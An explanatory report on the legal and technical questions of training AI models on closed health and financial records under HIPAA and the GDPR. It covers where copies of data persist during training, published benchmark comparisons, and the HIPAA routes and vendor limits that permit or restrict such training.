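# Training AI on Sensitive Health and Financial Data under HIPAA and the GDPR

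## What is a closed dataset, and what happens to it during training?

A closed dataset is a set of records that an organisation holds under legal or contractual duties and may not publish or freely share. In health care and finance, the main examples are patient files, insurance claims, card payments and credit histories. Two laws govern much of how hospitals, insurers, banks and payment firms may use such records to train AI models. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) has privacy rules that cover health information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR) covers information about people generally, including their finances. Both laws predate today's large language models, so how they apply to training depends on general terms such as "disclosure" and "processing", and on what physically happens to a record while a model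 trains on it.

### What the organisations hold

A hospital's most distinctive data are its clinical notes, the free text that doctors and nurses write at admission, during a stay and at discharge. A note that omits the patient's name may still contain identifying details, such as that the patient is a 58-year-old bus driver whose twin brother died of the same disease. Hospitals also keep coded records, which store diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results in fixed fields. For example, the code E11.9 in the International Classification of Diseases stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Hospitals also hold images such as X-rays, scans and photographs of tissue. The image file usually includes the patient's details in a header, and some ultrasound machines print the name on the image itself.

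Health insurers hold claims, which record who treated whom, for what, on which day and at what price. A claims file has less clinical detail than a hospital chart, but it covers the patient's care at different hospitals.

Banks and payment firms hold records of transactions. Each card payment is a row containing an account or card number, the amount, the time, the merchant, the merchant's line of business, the country, and perhaps a later mark that the customer disputed the charge. Lenders and credit bureaus keep credit files, which list a person's loans, limits and missed payments. A year of card payments can show much more than a single one, including where someone lives and works, which clinic they attend and which trade union they pay.

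### How a model trains on a record

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine what it outputs. A large language model has billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and measures the error. For a language model the right answer is the next word, or piece of a word, in a real text. For a fraud model it is whether a past payment turned out to be fraudulent. The software then works out, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would change the error. This quantity is the gradient, and in the simplest method of training each weight moves a little way against it:

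new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number engineers choose. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.4998. Each batch of records changes many weights slightly, and training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

Pre-training is the first and longest training run, in which a developer trains a model on a vast general collection, mostly public text. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. It can adjust every weight, or it can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that works alongside them.

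Access to a model's weights determines who can fine-tune it and where. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a hospital can fine-tune the model where it keeps its records. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but customers have to upload their training examples.

Giving a model a record at the moment of use is different from training on it. A doctor may paste a note into a chatbot and ask for a summary, or search software may fetch the note and add it to the question. The model computes its answer from the note, but its weights don't change. The company that runs the model still receives the note and may store it. If the company later trains on its stored conversations, the note becomes training data. A vendor's promise not to train on customer data therefore addresses only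 part of the privacy question, because the vendor may still store the data.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to two types of organisation, covered entities and business associates. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issues HIPAA's privacy and security rules, states in its guidance that other organisations do not have to comply with them.

A covered entity is a health plan, a healthcare clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data between formats), or a provider that sends health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. The definition includes nearly every American hospital, as well as health insurers and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. It excludes some companies that hold a lot of medical information, such as life insurers. Congress did not count them as health plans, as HHS explained in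 commentary that the law firm Bricker reproduces in *HIPAA Regulations*.

A business associate is a firm that handles protected health information for a covered entity. The legal definition, in *§ 160.103 Definitions* of the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), lists data analysis as a qualifying service and includes subcontractors. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on a hospital's notes is therefore a business associate, as is the cloud company that stores the notes for that vendor. The hospital must have a written contract, called a business associate agreement, that sets out what the vendor may do. A publisher does not become a business associate by releasing an open-weight model that the hospital downloads and runs itself, because the publisher receives no patient information.

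Protected health information, or PHI, is identifiable health information held by a covered entity or its business associate. It may be electronic, on paper or spoken. It covers a person's past, present or future health, the care they receive and the payment for that care, so hospital bills and biopsy reports are both PHI. Information without a name is still identifiable if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify the patient. The definition excludes records that a hospital keeps on its own staff as their employer, and information about anyone who has been dead for more than 50 years.

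HIPAA has no separate rules for AI. The law firm Foley told privacy officers in *HIPAA Compliance for AI in Digital Health* that AI does not change the rules on permitted uses of PHI. HHS's index of privacy guidance, last reviewed in April 2026, lists no document on AI. HHS changed the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing to. According to Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, the changes support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights over their information. The definitions here come from the regulation as it stood in July 2026, before those changes.

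### Whom the GDPR binds

Whether the GDPR applies depends mainly on the information and much less on the type of organisation. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name, an account number or location data can identify someone, and so can a combination of facts about them. The GDPR covers only living people, although member states may make their own rules for data about the dead. HIPAA protects a patient's notes for 50 years after death, which makes a considerable difference for an old hospital archive.

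The GDPR assigns duties to two roles. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, from collection and storage to use and erasure. A bank that decides to build a fraud model is the controller, and the cloud firm that runs the training on its instructions is a processor. If the cloud firm also uses the bank's transaction data to improve a product for its other clients, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

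The GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. These data include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, data on a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. Financial data are not on the list, so a bank's records are mostly ordinary personal data, though a payment to a union or a cancer clinic may reveal union membership or a health condition.

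The GDPR covers private firms and most public bodies. It applies to organisations established in the EU, even if the computation runs on servers in Virginia. It also applies to organisations established elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A patient's nationality is irrelevant, so a Boston hospital does not come under the GDPR merely by treating a French tourist.

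EU institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would keep the existing definition of personal data, though this position is not law.

The basic difference between the two laws is that HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. A cholesterol result is PHI in a hospital's files, but if the patient copies it into a fitness app whose maker isn't working for a covered entity, HIPAA does not apply to that copy, although consumer protection law may. Under the GDPR, the result is health data in both places, and the app's maker has its own duties for as long as the patient remains identifiable.

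### Two illustrative cases

The organisations and figures in these two cases are invented, as illustrations.

A US hospital group holds 2 million clinical notes. It wants to fine-tune an open-weight language model on them to draft discharge summaries for its doctors to correct. Under HIPAA, the group is a covered entity and the notes are protected health information (PHI).

An EU bank holds the card transactions of 5 million customers. It plans to train a model from scratch to score each new payment for likelihood of fraud, using past payments that its investigators have marked as genuine or fraudulent. The bank is a controller and the transactions are personal data.

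### Six places where a record may exist

Suppose one of the hospital group's notes describes a woman's treatment for heart failure. By the time the model is in use, the note or some trace of it may exist in six places: the source system, the training copy, the updates computed in training, the weights, the outputs, and the logs or backups. The law may treat each differently.

Training does not change the source system, which is the electronic record that her doctors read. The hospital holds the note there to treat her, under access controls built for that purpose.

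To train a model, engineers export the notes into a separate file, perhaps strip out names, and cut the text into the pieces that the model reads. This training copy is a second full version of the note, often open to different staff, and it serves a purpose other than her care. It remains PHI unless the group has put it through HIPAA's de-identification procedure. For the bank, making the copy is itself processing and requires a lawful ground.

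The software then computes an update from each batch, including the one that contains the woman's note. The update is a long list of numbers, with a gradient for every weight in training. On a single machine, the software normally overwrites this list in memory after a moment. In federated learning, where several institutions train one model without pooling their records, updates travel between organisations. HIPAA's definition of disclosure, in the eCFR, covers the release of information "in any manner" outside the entity that holds it. Whether sending an update discloses PHI depends on what the recipient could work out from it about a patient, and in some conditions an attacker can rebuild parts of the original records.

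After training, the group keeps the weights. They carry the combined effect of all 2 million notes, and for most notes nobody could identify which part of the weights came from one patient. But models retain some training records closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation, and the legal status of the weights depends heavily on how much the model has memorised. Weights are also easy to copy. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout a run, and the group cannot take back a file once it has published it.

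A model's output can be personal data regardless of how the law classifies its weights. If the model that drafts patient summaries includes the woman's name and diagnosis in another patient's summary, that text is identifiable health information about her. The bank's model produces only a score, which is personal data about the customer whose payment it rates. The score would seldom reveal much about the earlier customers whose transactions trained the model, although someone who can query a model many times may be able to test whether a given person's record was in the training data.

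Copies in logs and backups are the easiest to overlook. A training program that fails on a badly formatted note may print the whole note in its error report. Once the model is in use, the system may store every question and answer, and nightly backups may preserve a training copy that the engineers believe they have deleted. These copies matter to the bank because the GDPR's right to erasure lets a customer, on certain grounds, require a controller to delete her personal data without undue delay. Deleting her rows from the source system does not remove them from the training copy or the backups, so someone has to deal with each of those separately. It also does not reverse the changes that training on those rows has already made to the model's weights.

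## What does training on closed records add over using a general model?

Training on records is hard to undo, so it should bring a real benefit. The benefit also matters legally, because the GDPR allows many uses of personal data only where they are necessary for their purpose, and HIPAA limits many uses of PHI to the minimum necessary. A general model, trained mainly on public text, may do the same job without training on the organisation's records. Published tests suggest that training on records helps most in predicting events, such as a return to hospital or a loan default, from a person's history, and that the case for it is much weaker for answering medical questions.

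### Three ways to use a record

Local training means fine-tuning a general model on the organisation's own records or building a new model from them. The alternatives are prompting, which puts a record into the question, and retrieval, which uses search software to find passages and add them to the question.

Most of the studies below score predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, the AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who returned a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that doubles every patient's true risk scores the same as one that gives the true risks.

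### Predicting what will happen to a patient

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has run one of the most direct comparisons. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a family of language models called Lang1 on notes about 11.7 million patients, mixed with web text. They fine-tuned the models on past cases for five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness and whether an insurer would refuse the claim. On notes from 2024, newer than anything in the pre-training data, a Lang1 model with 1 billion weights had a mean AUROC of 0.852. DeepSeek R1, a general model with 671 billion weights released in January 2025, scored 0.725 from prompts alone, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.595.

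Much of Lang1's advantage came from the labelled cases, which record what later happened to the patient. Its predictions stayed close to chance during pre-training on unlabelled notes and became useful only after fine-tuning. A general model with 70 billion weights scored 0.805 after the team fine-tuned it on the same cases. Pre-training on the notes of 11.7 million people therefore added about 0.05 to Lang1's score, though this estimate is rough because the two models differ in size and the team fine-tuned them by different methods. The labelled dataset is also large, with readmission cases covering 421,429 patients.

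Lang1's developers ran these tests themselves. They estimate that training the 1-billion-parameter model costs about $180,000, which a large hospital system could afford.

Predicting death in hospital was the only one of the five tasks on which a general model came close to Lang1. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 from prompts alone, and Lang1 scored 0.959. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a general model can learn the signs of approaching death from public text because published medical literature describes them well.

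Several teams have made similar comparisons on MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that researchers can apply to use. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, turned coded histories into plain text and tested Mistral-7B, a small general model, before and after training on that text. *HERMES* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 mini with Clinical-LongFormer, a language model pre-trained on clinical notes. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, compared their 9-billion-weight model with XGBoost, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees. They had not trained MedJev on patient outcomes, but they had adapted it on notes from the same hospital. The table gives AUROC scores, which are comparable only within a row because the patients and inputs differ between rows.

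| Study | Without training on outcomes | Trained on the records | Readmission | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Mistral-7B, prompted | Mistral-7B, trained | 0.528 against 0.775 | 0.627 against 0.932 |
| *HERMES* | GPT-5.4 mini, prompted | Clinical-LongFormer | 0.501 against 0.666 | 0.724 against 0.709 |
| Lee and colleagues | MedJev | XGBoost | About equal | 0.926 against 0.902 |

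The prompted models were barely better than guessing on readmission. *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests this is because readmission depends on social and institutional factors that a short patient history may not capture. In that study, the best small general model scored 0.559 on readmission, and the best result with four worked examples added to the prompt was 0.614. MedJev did better, but it scored below XGBoost (0.745 to 0.809) when predicting from triage information whether an emergency patient would be admitted. That decision also depends partly on how a particular hospital works.

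In tests by Gupta and colleagues, XGBoost trained on simple counts of each patient's codes scored 0.742 on readmission, not far below the trained language model's 0.775. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore came from using past cases rather than from using a language model. A hospital that only wants readmission scores may not need a language model.

### How much a stronger general model can replace

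A better general model can make up for missing local training. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) took notes from 702 hospital admissions and wrote questions about what happened next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. Training a small adapter on these questions raised the score of an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters from 0.699 to 0.799. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 0.795 with no local training. With only 500 test questions, the difference between GPT-5 and the trained model is not meaningful. The three researchers work for a company whose software did the training, so they had no obvious reason to favor GPT-5.

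In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined a general model with a small amount of local training. GPT-5-mini summarised each patient's record and the risks it could find there, and a simple classifier trained on past outcomes turned those summaries into predictions. Over 15 tasks on Stanford records, the combination averaged 0.772, compared with 0.725 for a model that others had pre-trained on 2.57 million patients from the same population. With only ten positive and ten negative training cases, the combination scored 0.701 and the pre-trained model about 0.60.

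The Stanford test collection includes 6,739 patients. If that result holds elsewhere, a hospital could get good predictions by training on the outcomes of a few thousand people, which would make it harder to argue that it needs the notes of millions. However, the competing model was fairly small, and Jiang and colleagues found a gain from pre-training on notes.

Results are more mixed for models that use no local outcomes. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a test of Cedar on adult MIMIC records. In Cedar, a language model works through a record in several steps. It predicted death within a year of discharge better than every model trained on 2,239 patients. However, it came 0.041 behind the best of them on readmission and also did worse than at least one of them at predicting death in intensive care. Each task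 had 250 test patients, of whom 34 to 62 had the outcome, so small differences could be due to chance. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that prompted models did far worse than trained ones on three MIMIC tasks.

Many of the general models in these comparisons are small or more than a year old, and larger, newer ones may do better. A hospital that uses the gap to justify training should measure it again with a current general model.

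Where doctors act on a predicted percentage, it must also be accurate, even if the model ranks patients well. MedJev ranked patients well by their risk of dying, but its predicted risks differed from the actual death rates by 0.286 on average. Lee and colleagues cut this error to 0.007 by using 50 to 200 local cases to adjust two numbers. Even a model that needs no training may therefore need some local records before doctors can use its percentages.

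### Models trained on many hospitals' records

Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, has trained models on a much larger scale. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records from 310 health systems. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models called Comet, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's coded history, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, it generates many possible futures for that patient and counts how often the event occurs.

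Researchers from Epic, Microsoft and Yale tested Comet on 78 tasks. On readmission it scored 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model built only for that task. It generally matched or beat such models on the other tasks, but did worse on outcomes for patients with high cholesterol. The rival models were also trained on Cosmos records, so the result supports using one large model over many separate ones but does not show how a prompted general model would have done. Epic now calls the models Curiosity. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, twenty organisations are working to validate them before Epic builds them into its record system.

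A hospital may not have to train on its own patients' records if a model trained on other people's records works there. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, which researchers trained on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. They then tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes without changing its weights. Delphi-2M predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models for single diseases, though it also picked up biases from its training data. A version of Lang1 fine-tuned on New York cases also predicted readmissions in Boston about as well as one fine-tuned on Boston cases, with scores within 0.012 of each other.

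Differences in coding can make a model harder to use on records from elsewhere. When Gupta and colleagues applied the model pre-trained on the records of 2.57 million patients to Boston records, they could translate only 79.4% of the recorded events into codes the model could process.

### Predicting fraud and default

Banks and payment firms have published several models trained on customers' transactions, and they measured most of the results themselves. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that the financial app company Revolut trained with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The data cover 26 million users and 24 billion events, including payments, trades and taps in the app.

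The largest PRAGMA model detected fraud better than Revolut's existing model. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, improved by 16.7%, and recall, the share of all fraud that the model flags, improved by 64.7%. On credit scoring, a measure that combines precision and recall rose by 130.2%. Gains were much smaller at predicting which customers would be profitable, between 1.8% and 2.6%.

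Revolut withheld the underlying scores as commercially sensitive, which makes the percentages hard to judge. A 130.2% rise could be from 0.05 to about 0.12, or from 0.30 to about 0.69.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, reports a smaller gain against a clearer baseline. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) predicted which customers would be at least 65 days late on a payment six months later. The bank's existing model used 291 facts about each customer, such as average spending and credit bureau scores. Adding a model that reads the raw transactions raised the AUROC by a relative 1.25%, which would take a score from 0.800 to 0.810. Nubank considers this three times the gain of a typical successful update and now uses the model for more than 100 million customers.

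In a smaller test by the same team, the prepared facts alone gave better predictions than the raw transactions alone. The team also replaced its purpose-built model with Qwen3, a general open-weight language model, trained on the same customers. Qwen3 did about 0.4% worse and took 3.7 to 9 times as long to train. The text format was probably part of the problem, since only 24 transactions written as text fitted in the space that held 81 in Nubank's compact code.

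*TransactionGPT* (2025), from Visa Research, reports that a model trained on billions of payments detected anomalous transactions better than a competitive model already in use. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a later Visa model trained on six billion card transactions to predict a cardholder's next purchase.

Revolut and Nubank compared their new models with ones that had already learned from the firms' own customers. The gains therefore show what a better model can extract from customer records, not what a bank would lose by using none. That loss would probably be large, because only the bank and its partners know which past payments were fraudulent. It is harder for the bank in the earlier example to decide how much customer data the model needs. Accuracy at Nubank kept rising as the training data grew from 5 million rows to 100 million. Revolut used only 25 months of events, partly because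 older ones may reflect products and habits that no longer exist.

### Answering medical questions

Specialised models have a much less consistent advantage in answering medical questions. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test built on long patient dialogues, found that medical models did not reliably beat the strongest general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) reports similar results for questions about the quality of medical research, where general models did better in several cases.

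Medical training seems to help smaller models more than larger ones. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared two of Google's general Gemma 3 models with their medical versions. Medical training improved diagnosis in most specialties for the model with 4 billion weights. For the model with 27 billion, it helped in some specialties but gave no advantage in three, including radiology. *Medmarks* (2026) is more favourable to medical training, finding that medical models outperformed the general models they came from in most of its tests. A hospital choosing a product has to make a different comparison, between the best medical model and the best general one.

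*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) calls the assumption that medical models are inherently better a "specialisation fallacy". Its alternative, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it answers, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 6%.

These tests are weak evidence about the value of closed records, because many medical models learn largely from published papers and textbooks. Such material does not replace hospital notes for prediction. Lang1 beat a model of similar size that had extra training on biomedical text at every amount of labelled data, by up to 17.9 percentage points with only 100 examples.

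For the hospital group, drafting discharge summaries is closer to reading comprehension than to prediction. In the Lang1 experiments, pre-training alone improved reading comprehension but not prediction. The group should therefore try prompting a good general model first, and fine-tune only if its doctors have to correct too much. A model fine-tuned on notes may also leak them. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) warned against releasing models trained on MIMIC without checking for this.

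### Retrieval avoids training but not the law

General models don't contain a hospital's current drug list or the results of a patient's last scan, but retrieval can supply them. Typically, software splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* describes a project at Sheba, an Israeli hospital, to make the answers of OpenAI's models reflect how Sheba's doctors practise. OpenAI will not train on Sheba's data.

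Retrieval works well for facts that someone has written down, but less well for patterns spread over many patients, because it gives the model only a few cases at a time, while fine-tuning can draw on hundreds of thousands. Some systems try to narrow this gap by retrieving similar patients. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), the model compares the patient with two similar cases before estimating the risk of death or readmission, so a question about one person may involve the health data of two others.

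Prompting and retrieval still count as processing the records under the GDPR, and under HIPAA a hospital needs a business associate agreement before it sends PHI to a vendor's model. Demirel and colleagues ran their prompts through a HIPAA-compliant Microsoft service, even though the Stanford records were de-identified.

The search index is another copy of the records that the hospital has to secure. Unlike training, indexing is easy to reverse, because once the hospital deletes a patient's passages from the index, later answers no longer draw on them.

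## When does HIPAA let patient records be used to train a model?

HIPAA's Privacy Rule prohibits covered entities and business associates from using or disclosing PHI unless one of its provisions permits or requires it. No provision mentions training a model, so a hospital has to rely on a permission that HHS wrote for other activities. Which permission fits depends mostly on what the model is for. A hospital can usually train a model for its own work without asking its patients, but a software company usually can't rely on the same permission to improve a product for all its customers, even if it trains on the same notes.

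Four routes allow training on records that remain PHI. The section numbers refer to title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Route | Section | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, payment and healthcare operations | 164.506 | The purpose fits the rule's definitions |
| Authorisation | 164.508 | Each patient signs a form |
| Research under a waiver | 164.512(i) | A review board approves |
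| Limited data set | 164.514(e) | The hospital removes 16 types of identifier and the recipient signs a data use agreement |

A hospital can also de-identify its records, by methods called Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, after which the Privacy Rule no longer restricts them.

### Treatment, payment and operations

Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing a patient's care. A doctor who runs a model on a patient's notes to plan her care is using them for treatment. Training a model is harder to describe as treatment, because it doesn't help treat a patient who went home three years ago but whose notes are in the training data. Payment covers billing, claims and decisions about coverage. If a hospital trains a model to predict which claims an insurer will refuse, one of the tasks Lang1 learned, the training could probably count as either payment or operations.

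Most training for a hospital's own use fits best under healthcare operations. Section 164.501 defines these as certain activities that support the organisation's work as a provider or health plan, including assessing and improving quality, population-based work to improve health or reduce costs, care coordination, fraud detection, business planning and general administration. The definition plausibly covers a readmission model that helps a hospital choose which patients to call after discharge, or an insurer's model for finding fraudulent claims. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that calling a project "quality improvement" or "population health" does not by itself make it healthcare operations, because that depends on the facts of each use.

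The operations permission mainly covers an organisation's own activities. A hospital may disclose PHI to support another covered entity's operations only for some of the listed purposes, and only if both organisations have or had a relationship with the patient. Two hospitals with different patients therefore can't rely on this permission to exchange patient notes to build a better model for one of them.

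HIPAA also bars health insurers, except those that sell long-term care policies, from using genetic information for underwriting, which includes deciding who qualifies for cover and at what price. The ban applies even if the patient signs an authorization, so these insurers can't train an underwriting model on genetic test results.

### Where operations end

Section 164.501 defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Quality improvement counts as operations only if obtaining such knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. Building a readmission model is therefore operations when a hospital does it to reduce its own readmissions, but research when a university team builds the same model on the same records to learn whether language models can predict readmission in general. The university team would then need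 one of the other routes.

The test is the project's primary purpose, so publishing the results of an internal project does not necessarily make it research. But a team that planned a journal article from the start will find it hard to argue that publication was secondary. A hospital can avoid some of this difficulty by writing down its purpose before it copies any records.

Product development, such as training a model to license to other hospitals, fits the definitions less well because a hospital's work as a provider does not require it. The definition of operations mentions "business planning and development", but its examples concern running the organisation itself, such as managing costs. Some product development may count as research, since the research definition includes development and testing and has no exception for commercial sponsors. The hospital would then need authorisations,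 a waiver or a limited data set. Without HHS guidance on AI, hospitals rely on their lawyers' reading of definitions from 2000.

### Asking patients, or asking a review board

An authorisation is a signed form that describes what information will be disclosed, by whom, to whom and why. It can cover commercial development as well as research, which makes it the most flexible of the four routes. Since 2013 HHS has accepted authorisations for future research, if the form describes that research well enough for the patient to expect it. Outside research, a hospital generally can't make treatment depend on signing.

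Patient authorisation works best for new patients in a defined study. A hospital with an archive of millions of notes would have to contact past patients, some of whom will have moved, changed their names or died, and those who reply may differ medically from those who don't. A patient may also revoke an authorisation in writing, which stops further use of the record but does not affect what the hospital has already done in reliance on the authorisation. The hospital would therefore have to remove the record from later training runs, but probably would not have to retrain a finished model.

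When asking everyone is impracticable, researchers can apply for a waiver from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, or from a similar body called a privacy board. The board must find that

- the use poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy,
- the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and
- it could not practicably be done without PHI.

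To show minimal risk, the researchers need a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and written assurances that nobody will reuse the PHI except for a few permitted purposes.

A waiver plausibly covers training a model on old notes to answer a scientific question. The last of the board's three findings may be the hardest to support, because researchers have trained many clinical models on de-identified records, such as those in MIMIC. Applicants for a waiver would have to explain why their study can't do the same, perhaps because it links records from several sources by name. The assurances against reuse prevent a company that receives notes for one study from keeping them to build its next product. Federally funded research usually has to satisfy separate rules on human subjects too.

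A hospital can share a limited data set without patients' signatures or a waiver. It must remove names, street addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and 12 other types of identifier, both for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. It may leave in towns, postcodes and dates, which matter for models that predict when something will happen. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that limits what it may do with the data and forbids it to identify or contact the people in it. The data may be used only for research, public health or healthcare operations.

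A limited data set works well for coded records because their identifiers are mostly in known columns. For the hospital group's clinical notes, software would have to find every identifying name and number in free text, including the name of a patient's daughter or employer. A limited data set is still PHI, so accidentally releasing it can be a breach.

### What a vendor may do

A business associate may use PHI only as its contract with the hospital permits or as the law requires. Under section 164.504(e), the contract can't authorise anything the hospital couldn't do itself, except for the business associate's own "proper management and administration" and for data aggregation.

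HIPAA lets a hospital share recordings of patient visits with a transcription company because transcription supports the hospital's own treatment and operations. That permission does not cover using the recordings to improve the product the company sells to other customers, because that is the company's purpose, not the hospital's.

A vendor might argue that improving its product is part of the "proper management and administration" of its business. The regulation does not define that phrase, so the question is open, but the argument is much stronger for investigating a fault in the hospital's own account than for training a new commercial model. The vendor might also argue that the hospital benefits from better software. This is somewhat persuasive if the improvement is specific to the hospital, but almost any use of data could benefit a customer indirectly, so accepting the argument in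 general would leave the limit with little effect.

Morgan Lewis explains that data aggregation means combining PHI from several covered entities that a vendor serves, for analyses related to those entities' own operations. A vendor with three hospital clients could plausibly combine their notes to train a readmission model for the three of them, if each contract allowed it. Selling that model to a fourth hospital would go beyond their operations. More generally, the firm says that a vendor with permission to aggregate data may still lack permission to use them for broader AI development.

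Vendors that want to train general products therefore often ask for the right to de-identify the records. Section 164.502(d) lets a hospital give PHI to a business associate for this purpose, even if only the vendor will use the de-identified data, but the contract has to allow it. Many contracts with AI vendors now do, and Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises hospitals to look for such clauses. A hospital that overlooks one may unknowingly let the vendor train on its de-identified records.

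The same guidance recommends avoiding or limiting training on PHI unless the model runs in a closed environment developed by or for the covered entity. The regulation does not require a closed environment, but using one would make it easier for the vendor to meet its duties when the contract ends. The vendor must then return or destroy all PHI if feasible, including training copies, logs and backups. The contract should also state who keeps the weights, because it may be unclear whether they contain PHI.

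### How many records, and at what price

Even for a permitted purpose, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses to what that purpose needs, under the minimum necessary rule in sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d). It may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. The rule applies to training for operations and to research under a waiver, but not to uses that a patient has authorised.

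A hospital can test how much data it needs by training on 5%, 20% and 50% of the notes and measuring how quickly accuracy improves. If 100,000 notes produce summaries as good as 2 million do, the hospital will struggle to justify using the other 1.9 million. The Stanford results with small numbers of training cases suggest this could happen for some tasks. The rule also requires the hospital to identify which staff need the training copy and make reasonable efforts to limit access to those staff.

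Section 164.502(a)(5) prohibits selling PHI without the patient's authorisation, which must state that the hospital will be paid. A sale includes any disclosure for which the hospital directly or indirectly receives something of value from the recipient. HHS counts benefits other than money, so a software discount in exchange for identifiable notes could be a sale. A hospital that shares PHI for research may charge a reasonable fee that covers only the cost of preparing and sending the data. The ban covers limited data sets, because they are PHI, but not de-identified records.

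### Records under stricter rules

Some notes in an ordinary hospital archive fall under Part 2 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which protects records from federally assisted programmes that treat drug and alcohol problems. HHS moved these rules closer to HIPAA in 2024, and according to HIPAA Journal, organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. But consent is still usually required, so a hospital can't assume that the operations route covers these records as it does other patient records.

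Psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separately from the main record, require the patient's authorisation for almost any use other than the therapist's own treatment of the patient. The Privacy Rule's exception for training programmes covers students and trainees learning to counsel people, but not the training of software.

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states may protect patients more strictly. Texas's medical privacy law applies to almost anyone who stores or analyses identifiable health information, including companies that HIPAA does not cover. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of health data that HIPAA does not cover. A hospital group that operates in several states may have to apply different rules to different parts of one training set.

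### The new Privacy Rule and the stalled Security Rule

HHS published its final changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit agency, GAO, gives their effective date as 19 January 2027. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), covered entities then have 180 days to comply, or until mid-July 2027, and longer to amend some business associate agreements.

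Hospitals will then have to answer a patient's request for records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule also defines a "personal health application" as an app that a patient controls and that no covered entity or business associate manages. It provides for free electronic transfers to these apps.

Neither account includes a new permission to train models. The original 2021 proposal would have exempted care coordination from the minimum necessary rule, but the exemption concerned the care of individual patients and would not have helped a hospital assemble a training set. The transfers to apps may affect training more, because faster and cheaper transfers could give app makers outside HIPAA more health data to train on.

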